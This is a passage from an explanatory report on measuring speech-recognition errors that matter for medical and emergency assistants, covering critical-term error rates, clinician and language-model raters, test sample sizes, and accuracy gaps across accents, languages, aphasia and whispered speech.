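Medical terms that a recognizer adds but nobody said need a separate count. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), which covers Hausa, a West African language, measures what share of 790 spoken medical terms a recognizer missed and does not count any that it added. By that measure, a recognizer could insert "warfarin" into every transcript without worsening its score. Behling includes invented terms in the error total, but reporting them separately, for example per 1,000 questions, is probably clearer.

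### Asking clinicians what each error would change

The critical-term error rate still treats all wrong terms alike. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study of mistakes by AI agents rather than recognizers, gives one way to grade them by harm. It assigns the highest of its four harm levels to a dose ten times too high and the second highest to a dose ten times too low. The levels also depend on the patient's laboratory results. They follow written rules, but no clinician has reviewed them.

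Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked clinicians directly. They collected 298 patient utterances that speech recognizers had transcribed imperfectly. Google's Chirp had transcribed 123 of them, from real calls by Dora, an automated agent from the company Ufonia that phones patients after cataract surgery. Deepgram's Nova-3 had transcribed the other 175, from the same set of mock consultations that Behling used.

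Two eye doctors compared what each patient had said with the transcript, with a few earlier turns of the conversation for context. They then judged whether someone who had only the transcript would understand the patient's condition differently:

- 0: no change in understanding
- 1: a change with minimal clinical impact
- 2: a change with significant clinical impact

In the instructions' examples, a transcript scores 2 if it reads "it's painful" when the patient said their eye was "not painful, just a bit gritty", and 1 if it makes an occasional smoker seem to vape as well.

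The doctors gave the same rating to 79% of the pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the errors were harmless, and two people who both answer 0 most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each doctor gave the same mix of ratings but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ellis and colleagues report a kappa of 0.54, which implies that pₑ was about 54%, since (0.79 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.54. The doctors therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Most disagreements were between ratings of 0 and 1, and the doctors later met to settle on a single rating for each pair. Because their initial agreement was only moderate, one clinician's opinion is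 an unreliable basis for a safety score.

The sample can't show how often serious errors happen. Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added some very bad ones, so the average word error rate was 51%.

In this sample, automatic scores mostly don't track the doctors' ratings. Ellis and colleagues tested 28 scores on 278 of the pairs using Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. The values here omit the sign, because some scores count errors and others measure similarity. Word error rate had a tau of 0.21, and BERTScore, a popular measure of similarity in meaning, was hardly better at 0.23. The highest tau, 0.42, was for a score from a model trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another.

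In one consultation, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat", but the transcript read "not so", which doesn't make clear whether the throat was closing, a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The word error rate for that answer was 12%. Another patient's "been feeling fine actually" became "it's sitting fine actually", which had a word error rate of 33% but didn't change the clinical meaning. The dangerous transcript did better on all 28 scores. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the problem, so it is an extreme case.

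Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, found a similar mismatch when they added steady background noise to 272 simulated consultations. Word error rate rose by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of unsafe clinical notes written from the transcripts nearly doubled. One transcript of the noisy audio omitted the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash". In another, the "3 or 4 flights of stairs" that a patient could climb became "three or four steps". A language model judged which notes were unsafe by comparing them with facts that physicians had checked.

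### Why "isn't" barely changes a similarity score

Ellis and colleagues give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". One would expect a score based on meaning to fall sharply. Many such scores, however, turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

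Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first two describe the topic, and the third is positive if the sentence affirms something and negative if it denies it. The first sentence might be (3, 4, 1) and the second (3, 4, −1). Their similarity is (9 + 16 − 1) / 26 = 0.92, because the sentences share a topic and two of the three numbers describe it. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single one stands for "not", but the effect is much the same.

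Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth placed the two equally close. The models did better on other close paraphrases, but still placed the negation closer about a quarter of the time.

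Wrong numbers may affect similarity scores even less. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) lists how far one embedding model's similarity score fell for different errors in translated sentences. A negation lowered it by 0.14, a misspelled word by 0.03 and a replaced number by 0.01. By that measure, "fifty" for "fifteen" is a smaller error than a typo. Retraining the model on negated sentences increased the drop for a negation to 0.65, but the drop for a replaced number to only 0.02. Newer models may handle numbers better, but a developer should check this before relying on such a score for doses.

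Similarity scores predict which transcript people prefer much better than word error rate does. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used French data in which people had picked the better of two faulty transcripts. Where everyone agreed, the best similarity score matched their choice 90% of the time, compared with 63% for word error rate. GPT-4.1 matched it 94% of the time, though this fell to 79% when disputed cases were included. But people can prefer a transcript with the wrong dose, especially if it reads well.

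### A language model as the rater

Having doctors rate every error in every new version of a recognizer would be slow and expensive, so Ellis and colleagues tried to automate the rating. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, what was said in a conversation and what the recognizer transcribed, and asked it to explain the differences and choose a rating of 0, 1 or 2. An optimization program tested the instructions on a few of 218 training examples at a time, had Gemini describe what went wrong and asked it for a better version. The researchers used another 30 examples to select the best instructions and kept 50 for the final test.

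During tuning, the judge earned or lost points according to this table:

| Doctors' rating | Judge answers 0 | Judge answers 1 | Judge answers 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no change) | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| 1 (minimal impact) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 (significant impact) | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The largest penalty, −1.2, is for calling a serious error harmless. It is only slightly larger than the −1.0 for the opposite mistake, though Ellis and colleagues describe it as heavy. Suppose an error has a 30% chance of being serious and is otherwise harmless. Answering 0 (harmless) earns 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.48 points on average, which is better than answering 1, which earns 0.33, or 2, which loses 0.25. If the penalty were −5, answering 0 would lose 0.66 points on average and 1 would be the best answer. The larger penalty seems more appropriate for an assistant that discusses overdoses,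 even though people would have to review more false alarms.

On the 50 test examples, the judge matched the agreed ratings 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.816. The two doctors' original ratings matched the agreed ones 94% and 80% of the time, but the doctors had an advantage because they had settled the agreed ratings themselves. Judging by the scores published for each category, 31 of the 50 errors were harmless, so a judge that always answered 0 would have been right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

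The same scores imply that the test contained only 11 to 13 serious errors and that the judge labelled 11 of them correctly. With so few, the test can't rule out that the judge would miss one serious error in five. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's overall accuracy is 82% to 96%.

Other reasons for caution are that all the conversations were in English and that the eye doctors were rating general-practice consultations as well as cataract calls. Another is that six of the ten authors work for Ufonia, which sells Dora and would benefit from a cheap way to show that its transcripts are safe. The code and the ratings of the mock consultations are public, so others can check that part, but the Dora calls are private.

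The result also comes from one model with one set of instructions. When Ellis and colleagues gave the same instructions to other models, kappa was 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for a small Llama model, against 0.79 for Gemini over repeated runs. The comparison favours Gemini because the instructions were tuned on it. All these models are also now more than a year old. Still, a developer who changes the judge's model should test the judge against clinicians again.

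Judges in other languages have had mixed results. *LASER* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.94 between a judge's scores and people's scores for Hindi transcripts. In *WAXAL* (2026), which covers African languages, the correlation with native speakers' scores was 0.74 for Akan and 0.68 for Amharic, based on 99 samples in total. Both judges rated how much of the meaning survived, which is only part of what determines harm.

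*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge may overlook the errors that models of its own family tend to make, so it makes sense to choose a judge from a different family than the assistant's model. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) repeats each judgment and swaps the order of the texts, which makes the scores steadier but would not reveal errors that both models overlook. This kind of judge also needs the words actually spoken for comparison, so it can grade test recordings but can't warn a user during a conversation.

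### Scoring recognizers by what a language model can undo

Some recognition errors may not matter because the language model can work out what the person meant. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, propose to judge recognizers by the errors that remain after language models have corrected the transcripts. On recordings of political speeches, GPT-4o mini cut the word error rate of the weakest recognizer from 44% to 22%. But it made some good transcripts worse, in one case raising the rate from 2.8% to 4.3%.

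They then introduced the answer error rate, the share of questions whose answers change when the transcript replaces the correct text. One language model writes questions about the correct text. A second answers each question twice, once from the correct text and once from the transcript, and a third checks whether the two answers differ in meaning. On one set of read speech, the answer error rate was 25% to 30% for every recognizer, even those with word error rates of about 3%.

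Some of those differences may not come from speech recognition errors. A language model can give different answers to the same question about the same text, and Pulikodan and colleagues report no control test in which the model answered twice from the correct text. Without that test, it's hard to know how much of the 25% is due to recognition errors.

Even with a control, the measure could lead a developer to choose the wrong recognizer. Suppose one recognizer makes 100 errors and the language model corrects 95, leaving five wrong drug names. Another makes 40 and the model corrects 30, leaving ten harmless errors such as "the" for "my". The first leaves fewer errors but is more dangerous. This is realistic because Pulikodan and colleagues found that language models often fail to correct uncommon words. A model might also change an unusual dose that the recognizer got right.

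The answer error rate has a similar weakness because a question about the speaker's mood counts as much as one about the dose. The measure is more useful if the developer writes the questions around critical terms and runs them with the same language model that the finished assistant uses.

A related score, from *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), combines similarity in sound and meaning with a check for contradictions. It correlated at 0.89 with people's ratings of transcripts of impaired speech, but when Ellis and colleagues tried it on their clinical pairs, its tau was only 0.39. Tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that a score that works on general speech will work on medical advice.

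### How many critical terms a test needs

Once experts or a validated judge have rated the errors, a developer can report the number of serious errors per 1,000 spoken critical terms. This measure can reverse a ranking of recognizers based on critical-term error rate. If one recognizer gets 40 terms in 1,000 wrong, two of them seriously, and another gets 20 wrong, six seriously, the second has half the error rate but three times as many serious errors. For sums of money, the developer can work out part of the rating by calculating how much a wrong amount would cost.

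Serious errors may be rare enough that a test finds none. If errors are independent, a recognizer that gets 1% of critical terms wrong still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting 300 in a row right. In general, after *n* terms with no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/*n*.

The table applies this rule to an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day, each with one critical term:

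| Critical terms tested without an error | Error rate could be as high as | Wrong terms per day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true number may be far lower, but a test of 300 terms with no errors can't rule out 1,000 wrong terms a day. If the test finds one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or 1,600 a day. If 2.7% of the words in ordinary conversation are medical terms, it takes about 11,000 words to collect 300 terms and 1.1 million to collect 30,000, so it is more efficient to write test questions full of drug names and doses.

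Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search for them was. For speech, this means checking that the term list was complete and that the judge didn't miss anything. The rule also assumes that the tested terms resemble those in real use. Ten people reading the same 30 drug names produce 300 recordings but leave thousands of other drug names untested.

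According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. If the 300 terms are split evenly among speakers with ten accents, each accent has only 30, and 3/30 is 10%. The assistant could therefore be getting one critical term in ten wrong for any one of those accents, even though the test found no errors.

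## Comparing error rates across accents and languages

An assistant that gets 5% of drug names wrong on average might get 3% wrong for nine users in ten and 23% wrong for the rest. Testers therefore have to report results separately by accent, language, age and any condition that affects speech. For a fair comparison, each group should say the same sentences into similar microphones, with similar background noise. Otherwise one group may have more errors only because its members said harder words or spoke in noisier rooms. Testers also need to report a critical-term error rate for each group, because two groups can have similar word error rates even when the assistant gets far more drug names wrong for one of them.

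Testers also need enough people in each group, and extra recordings from the same few people are a poor substitute. If a recognizer struggles with someone's voice, it will probably struggle with most of that person's recordings. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A set of *n* recordings, with *m* from each speaker, is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent recordings, where ρ measures how alike one speaker's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different speakers' results) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is 0.2. If ten people each read 30 drug names, their 300 recordings are equivalent to 300 / 6.8 = 44 independent ones. If a hundred people each read three names, their 300 recordings are equivalent to 300 / 1.4 = 214. If the recognizer gets 10% of the names wrong, the margin of error is about 9 percentage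 points with ten speakers and 4 with a hundred.

### Black and white speakers in the United States

Koenecke and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2020. They tested five commercial systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026). The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026). Different vocabulary could have explained some of that gap, so they also compared a subset of phrases in which both groups used identical words. The gap was no smaller, as Mojarad and Tang (2026) note in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*.

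Those systems are long out of date. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) has the newest detailed measurements. It tested nine open models on about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups on all nine models. The table compares two of the models with the 2020 averages.

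| Recognizer | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five commercial systems (2020) | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Qwen made fewer errors on Black speakers than any other model in the test, although it looks much less fair than Whisper when judged by the ratio. Whisper's gap is small mainly because it did unusually badly on white speakers, with an error rate above its overall average of 7.8%. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the relative gap. The error rate matters more for a medical assistant, since a Black patient is safer with Qwen. The ratio is still useful because it shows that white speakers have gained most from a better model.

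The fall from 35% to 8.5% doesn't show how much recognizers have improved for Black speakers, because short sentences read aloud are easier to transcribe than conversation. A 2026 study by Metzger and colleagues, which Mojarad and Tang cite, is a better guide to the trend. It tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of recordings and found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

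None of these figures is a critical-term error rate, and an average over all words can make a gap look small. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) had people from four ethnic groups read a list of words, each inside the phrase "write ___ today". Averaged over four commercial systems, the word error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. Two of the three words never changed, so if every error was in the test word, the systems got 60% of the test words wrong for African American speakers and 45% for white speakers. IBM's system had no gap between these two groups. The study controlled what people said, but each group had only four speakers, too few to represent it well, and the systems date from 2022.

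### Street names

The clearest evidence on errors in a critical term, in this case a street name, comes from Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*. They asked 78 people in the United States to record themselves saying where they were, in phrases such as "I'm on Alemany". Each person said the same 29 San Francisco street names, which gave 2,262 recordings. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft transcribed them. The scoring did not count harmless spelling differences, such as "Servantes" for "Cervantes", as errors.

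On average the models got 44% of the street names wrong, according to the paper, which appeared on 12 February 2026. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a company post about the same research from eleven days later, gives 39%. The post describes the same number of speakers, recordings and models and doesn't explain the difference. The results by group are the same in both:

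| | Speaks only English | Primary language is not English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Street names transcribed correctly | 64% | 46% |
| Average distance from the intended place after an error | 1.26 miles | 2.4 miles |

The researchers measured the distances by looking up both the spoken and the transcribed street on Google Maps. When someone whose primary language isn't English calls an ambulance, the system is more likely to mishear the street, and the wrong street is likely to be farther from the correct one.

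These short phrases lack most of the context that helps a recognizer with ordinary speech. "I'm on" could come before any street in the city. Together AI reports that Whisper-Large has a word error rate of 14% on general speech but got 27% of the street names wrong. Even when Zhou and colleagues gave the recognizer a list of the possible names, it still got about one street in four wrong (76% accuracy).

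The 18-percentage-point gap may be less precise than it looks. The public version of the dataset has 92 speakers, about half of them from the original study. Most are multilingual and count English among their primary languages, while only 12 speak just English and only 14 have a primary language other than English. If the original groups were as small, a few unusual voices could have moved either group's figure by several points. In addition, many of the street names are Spanish, and Spanish speakers may pronounce them more faithfully than most San Franciscans do but less like the recordings used to train recognizers.

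The researchers then trained a recognizer on synthetic speech. They first tried to clone the voices of people with foreign accents, but the software kept the voice and replaced the accent with an American or British one. So they had the software speak foreign-language sentences containing an English street name, such as "Estoy en Washington". It pronounced the name with Spanish sounds, and the researchers cut out the name to use as a training example. They did this in 16 languages.

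Training Whisper-base, a small model, on fewer than 1,000 of these clips more than doubled its accuracy for people whose primary language isn't English (a relative gain of 116%). The gain for multilingual speakers was 60%. The paper's abstract gives nearly 60% for the first group, so the exact size of the benefit is unclear. The training clips contained the same street names as the test. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model on other street names, its overall accuracy hardly changed, although it did improve for the speakers for whom it had been least accurate. Training on the names a system needs to recognize is still practical, because a city can download a list of all its streets and a pharmacy has a list of all its drugs.

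### Accents and medical speech

Ginjala and colleagues also compared six English accents, using volunteers' recordings from Common Voice, a public collection. Every model made the most errors on Indian and African accents. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rates varied least across accents, from 4.4% to 8.0%. The speakers did not all read the same sentences, and differences in wording or microphones may account for part of the gap between accents.

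The largest Whisper model did worse on Indian accents than the smallest, with a word error rate of 19.0% against 17.6%. The medium model did better than both, at 13.2%. About half of the largest model's errors were words that nobody had said. In one recording, it transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The other models transcribed the same recordings with far fewer invented words, so the accent alone can't be the cause. An invention like this replaces several words with a fluent, plausible alternative, so a language model would have little basis for detecting the error.

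A recognizer's error rates may be similar across accents in quiet recordings but differ in noise. Adding moderate noise raised Qwen's error rate for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%. With the smallest Whisper model, inserting a silence a quarter as long as the recording multiplied the error rate for African accents by about four but barely affected the rate for Canadian accents. It therefore makes sense to test each accent with the noise and pauses of real calls.

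There is less evidence about accents and medicines specifically. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) cite research in which medical dictation software made more errors on accented speech. They also note that such software's errors include wrong drug names and doses. Behling's accented recordings, described earlier, have no matching set from speakers without those accents, so they can't show how many of the errors the accents caused.

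Palanica and colleagues' 2019 test of Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri comes closer to a fair comparison, because every participant said the same drug names. Even with the same words, the effect of a foreign accent varied by product, which is a reason to repeat the test on whatever recognizer an assistant uses now.

### Error rates by language

Most of the commercial and open systems that *Beyond Word Error Rate* tested in October and November 2026 had word error rates between 4% and 10% on English speech in quiet conditions. The speaker was reading prepared messages, so this is close to a best case. Recognition of spontaneous speech is now almost as accurate in some African languages, but far less accurate in others.

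The first three columns of word error rates below come from *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), which tested recognizers on unscripted speech. The last two come from *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026), which collected conversations and podcasts in which people mix an African language with English.

| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Omnilingual CTC 7B | Sahara-v2 | Sahara-v2, mixed with English | Best of five systems, mixed with English |
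| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili | 7.6% | 7.8% | 7.1% | 43.3% | 34.1% |
| Kinyarwanda | 16.5% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 56.3% | 30.7% |
| Zulu | 23.7% | 20.2% | 25.6% | 81.0% | 48.2% |
| Amharic | 24.9% | 32.7% | 25.3% | 50.4% | 24.6% |
| Yoruba | 29.6% | 36.1% | 27.1% | 89.7% | 45.5% |
| Luganda | 31.5% | 42.2% | 39.3% | 90.0% | 43.9% |
| Igbo | 42.5% | 45.9% | 28.7% | 83.6% | 46.9% |
| Fulani | 72.9% | 55.7% | 35.2% | not tested | not tested |

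Swahili and Kinyarwanda have more recorded speech for training than most African languages, and Fulani has much less. But some of the low error rates may understate how often recognizers make mistakes on new speech. Several recognizers did better on spontaneous Kinyarwanda than on read Kinyarwanda, the reverse of what one would expect. Awobade and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on the test recordings or similar ones.

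All three researchers work at Intron Health, which makes Sahara. To find faulty recordings, they listened to the ones on which their best-performing model made the most errors, then removed the bad ones. This could favour that model, even if each removal was justified.

Sahara's average word error rate was 16.1% for both health and general sentences, and Gemini did slightly better on health. These results are weak evidence about medicines because a language model labelled the sentences by subject, and people who checked a sample found that only 42% of its labels were right. The reported error rate for numbers is the word error rate of whole sentences that contain a number, so a ten-word sentence with only the dose wrong counts as 10%. Sahara's 20.3% could therefore mean that it got most of the numbers right or most of them wrong.

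The best system in *Voice of India* (2026) had the lowest error rate in 13 of 15 languages, but its error rate was still 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili, which each have millions of speakers. Most of the other systems generally had error rates above 20%, and one sometimes exceeded 100%.

Developers who want to run a recognizer themselves have fewer good options. Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *PazaBench*, ran 52 open models on 39 African languages. The eleven most accurate had median word error rates between 32% and 54%. The twelfth was at 96%, so its transcripts were useless in a typical language. Nineteen of the 52 models were trained only on English, so the test is better evidence of how few models are suitable than of how well a suitable one works.

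### Mixed languages and missing ones

Many people switch languages in the middle of a conversation, which can make their speech much harder to recognize. In the table, Sahara-v2's error rate was 7.1% for Swahili and 43.3% for Swahili mixed with English. The two tests also used different recordings and scoring rules, so the mixing doesn't account for the whole difference. However, Ashungafac and colleagues told every system the main language of each recording in advance, which a real assistant often wouldn't know.

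The recognizer may leave out the words in the second language. In one Swahili recording, a builder mentions "plaster work" three times in English. The Omnilingual model dropped the phrase every time and produced a fluent Swahili transcript about unspecified work. The missing words were only a few of the 33 in the recording, so they hardly affected the overall error rate. A recognizer could also drop the names of medicines when people say them in English, as the Korean nurses in an earlier example did.

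The language setting can make this much worse. *Beyond Word Error Rate* joined clips in different languages into 400 recordings and counted a language as lost if fewer than 20% of its words appeared in the transcript. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and a self-hosted version of Whisper lost the other language in 86% to 99% of the recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to between 33% and 46%. Three other systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, lost it in at most 20% of recordings, even when set to English. Suppose a user asks in English whether ibuprofen is safe and then adds in Spanish that she is pregnant. If the recognizer drops the second sentence, the language model receives what looks like a complete question, with nothing to prompt a warning about pregnancy.

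A recognizer can also officially support a language without being usable in it. Whisper-Large-v3 supports four of the 19 African languages in *WaxalNet* (2026), but its word error rates in those four ranged from 78% to 117%. Training on recordings in the right languages helped a lot. An Omnilingual model adapted this way averaged 31.5% across all 19, which is still far too high for medical advice.

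Unsupported languages rarely appear in tables of error rates because there is no system to measure. Two leading recognizers for Indian languages cover the 22 that the Indian constitution lists, according to *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), which also tests many tribal languages that other benchmarks leave out. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, treat a missing language as a failure in its own right and note that assistants may fall back to English when this happens. A developer could at least report what share of the intended users speak an unsupported language, and check that the assistant tells them it doesn't support their language instead of transcribing their speech as another one.

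### Why word error rates don't compare well across languages

A word carries more information in some languages than in others. The Swahili word *tumeshamaliza* means "we have already finished". If a recognizer gets only the part meaning "finished" wrong, the word error rate is 100% in Swahili (one word of one) but 25% in English (one word of four). A 20% word error rate may therefore mean less lost meaning in Swahili than in English.

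Character error rate reduces this problem, since a word with one wrong letter isn't counted as completely wrong. The most accurate model in the tests by Muchai and colleagues had a median character error rate of 9% and a median word error rate of 34%. But the amount of speech a character represents also varies by language. An Amharic character usually stands for a whole syllable, as a Korean one does, while an English letter stands for a single sound or none. A recognizer that writes Amharic in Latin letters gets almost every character wrong, even if a reader could work out what the person said. Muchai and colleagues recommend reporting both rates.

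Tone is another difficulty. In Yoruba, *igba* without tone marks can mean "two hundred", "time", "calabash" or "garden egg". Some evaluators remove the marks before scoring, so a recognizer can be scored as correct without distinguishing between these words. Ashungafac and colleagues keep the marks, which is one reason their error rates for Yoruba and Igbo are higher than many published ones. Keeping them is safer for an assistant that handles amounts.

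Spelling rules also affect error rates. *Voice of India* accepts several spellings of the same word because many Indian languages allow them, and a stricter test would give higher error rates for the same transcripts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in languages without a standard written form, a recording may have no single correct transcript to measure errors against.

For these reasons, a bank that offers the same assistant in English and Yoruba shouldn't compare the two word error rates. A better method is to have speakers of both languages make the same requests, with the same sums, and count how many sums reach the language model correctly. Each wrong sum then counts as one error, however many words or characters it takes to say in either language.

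### Speech affected by illness, age or whispering

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. People who have it may search for words, repeat themselves or use the wrong word, and many also find typing difficult, so they depend on voice more than most users. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. Every service had a higher error rate for people with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The gap remained when the researchers compared recordings from people of similar age, sex, education and ethnicity.

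Error rates differed widely between types of aphasia, which the average doesn't show. The rate was about 7% for people without aphasia, 12% for those with anomic aphasia, a mild form, and 31% for those with global aphasia, the most severe. Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia. Only 12 people had global aphasia, so that last ranking is uncertain. Even so, a clinic for stroke patients would learn little from a leaderboard based on healthy speakers. The transcripts date from October 2023, and newer versions of the services may do better.

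The ranking also depended on how evaluators tidied the text. Whisper did better than Amazon's service when they removed little, and worse when they removed hesitations, fragments and repetitions. Six people with aphasia whom the researchers consulted all preferred the tidiest version, because it was closest to what they had meant. If someone giving a dose says "fifteen, I mean fifty", the program has to remove "fifteen" and keep "fifty".

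Pauses were linked to more errors even in a statistical model that accounted for aphasia, age and background noise. Each additional percentage point of silence in a recording raised the word error rate by about 0.2 points, so a recording with 30 points more silence would have an error rate about 6 points higher. That is nearly as much as the 7 points associated with aphasia itself. Mei and colleagues also had to change a setting in Microsoft's service because the default version stopped transcribing during long pauses.

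Lin and colleagues describe how an assistant in a live conversation can reply too early to people who need time to think mid-sentence. Someone might say "Can I take hydroxyzine" and then pause while trying to remember the name of another medicine. If the assistant answers during the pause, it misses the drug interaction the person was asking about, even though it transcribed every word correctly. Word error rate on complete recordings doesn't measure this kind of failure.

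The evidence on age is less consistent. In the study of aphasia, error rates were highest for older speakers and lowest for middle-aged speakers, with young speakers in between. Ginjala and colleagues found that the age group with the highest error rate depended on the type of recognizer. A developer whose users are mostly over 70 should probably test the recognizer with people of that age instead of relying on either result.

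Recognizing whispers matters in emergencies, since a caller may be hiding from someone. *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that Zoom's recognizer and GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate on quiet English (7.4% and 7.3%). On whispered English, GPT-Live-Transcribe's error rate was 8.8% and Zoom's was 34.7%, mostly because Zoom left words out. That comparison used one speaker, but a second test with 107 speakers found a similar split. Four systems lost 7% to 31% of whispered words, while six others lost less than 2%.

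### Why the gaps exist

One explanation is that recognizers were trained on too few recordings of some groups. *This Wasn't Made for Me* attributes the racial gap mainly to training data dominated by standard American English. Written training data is just as uneven. African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections, according to research that Mojarad and Tang cite. Sahara-v2.5 cut the average error rate on mixed speech to 35.9%, from 59.9% for Sahara-v2. This suggests how much regional training can achieve, though Sahara's makers don't separate the effect of new data from that of other changes.

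More data doesn't always close a gap, however. Mojarad and Tang describe a study of Irish in which every dialect had an equal share of the training data, and the recognizer still did better on some dialects than on others. In the street-name study, training on synthetic speech in one language gave speakers of that language no particular advantage. Varied pronunciation seems to have mattered more than matching each group's language.

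Another explanation is pronunciation. Scott and colleagues link errors on African American speech to differences in vowels, such as saying "pen" like "pin". The racial gap persists on identical phrases, which also suggests that pronunciation matters, since vocabulary and grammar can't be the whole cause. This explanation overlaps with the one about training data, because a recognizer has trouble with a pronunciation largely when its training data contained few examples of it.

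Mojarad and Tang tried to measure two features of African American English in 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 people. The features were dropping the last consonant of a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Leaving out the verb raised the word error rate more than dropping the consonant, which mostly affected the word itself and had little effect on the rest of the sentence. Larger or better-trained models had lower error rates overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

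For an assistant that gives medical advice, errors on a missing "is" may be less dangerous than errors on final consonant clusters. A recognizer that changes "she happy" to "she's happy" is marked wrong but keeps the meaning. One that fails on a final consonant cluster could lose the name of the antidepressant Zoloft. Developers who used word error rate to decide which of the two features to work on would choose the wrong one.

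Some of the gap may come from microphones, phone lines and noise. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the compression used on phone calls degrades women's voices more than men's. The software around the recognizer can also discard speech before transcription begins. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, a filter that removes apparent silence raised Whisper's error rate on whispered speech from 10.1% to 51.4%. More training data for the recognizer would not have recovered the words that the filter removed.

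The recognizer's design may also matter. Ginjala and colleagues compared two models of similar size and found a much smaller gap between accents in the one that compresses the sound less. Its highest error rate for any accent was 1.8 times its lowest, compared with 3.3 times in the other model. But its gap between ethnic groups was larger, at 3.0 times compared with 2.5, so less compression doesn't narrow every gap.

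A developer who finds a gap can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. Having both groups read the same list of drug names into the same phone removes differences in wording and equipment. Feeding those recordings directly to the recognizer, without the silence filter, shows whether the surrounding software is at fault. If the gap remains, the developer can train the recognizer on recordings from half of the speakers in the group with more errors and test it on the other half, using drug names that were not in the training set. An improvement would suggest that the recognizer lacked examples of how those speakers talk, not just examples of the names.

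## Following a wrong word into the assistant's answer

Once a wrong word is in the transcript, four things can happen. The language model may work out the right word from context. The error may not affect the answer. The assistant may fail in a way the user notices. Or it may give a fluent answer to a question the user never asked. Here is how each could happen to someone who says "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine.

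| Outcome | The user's question | Transcript of the drug name | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
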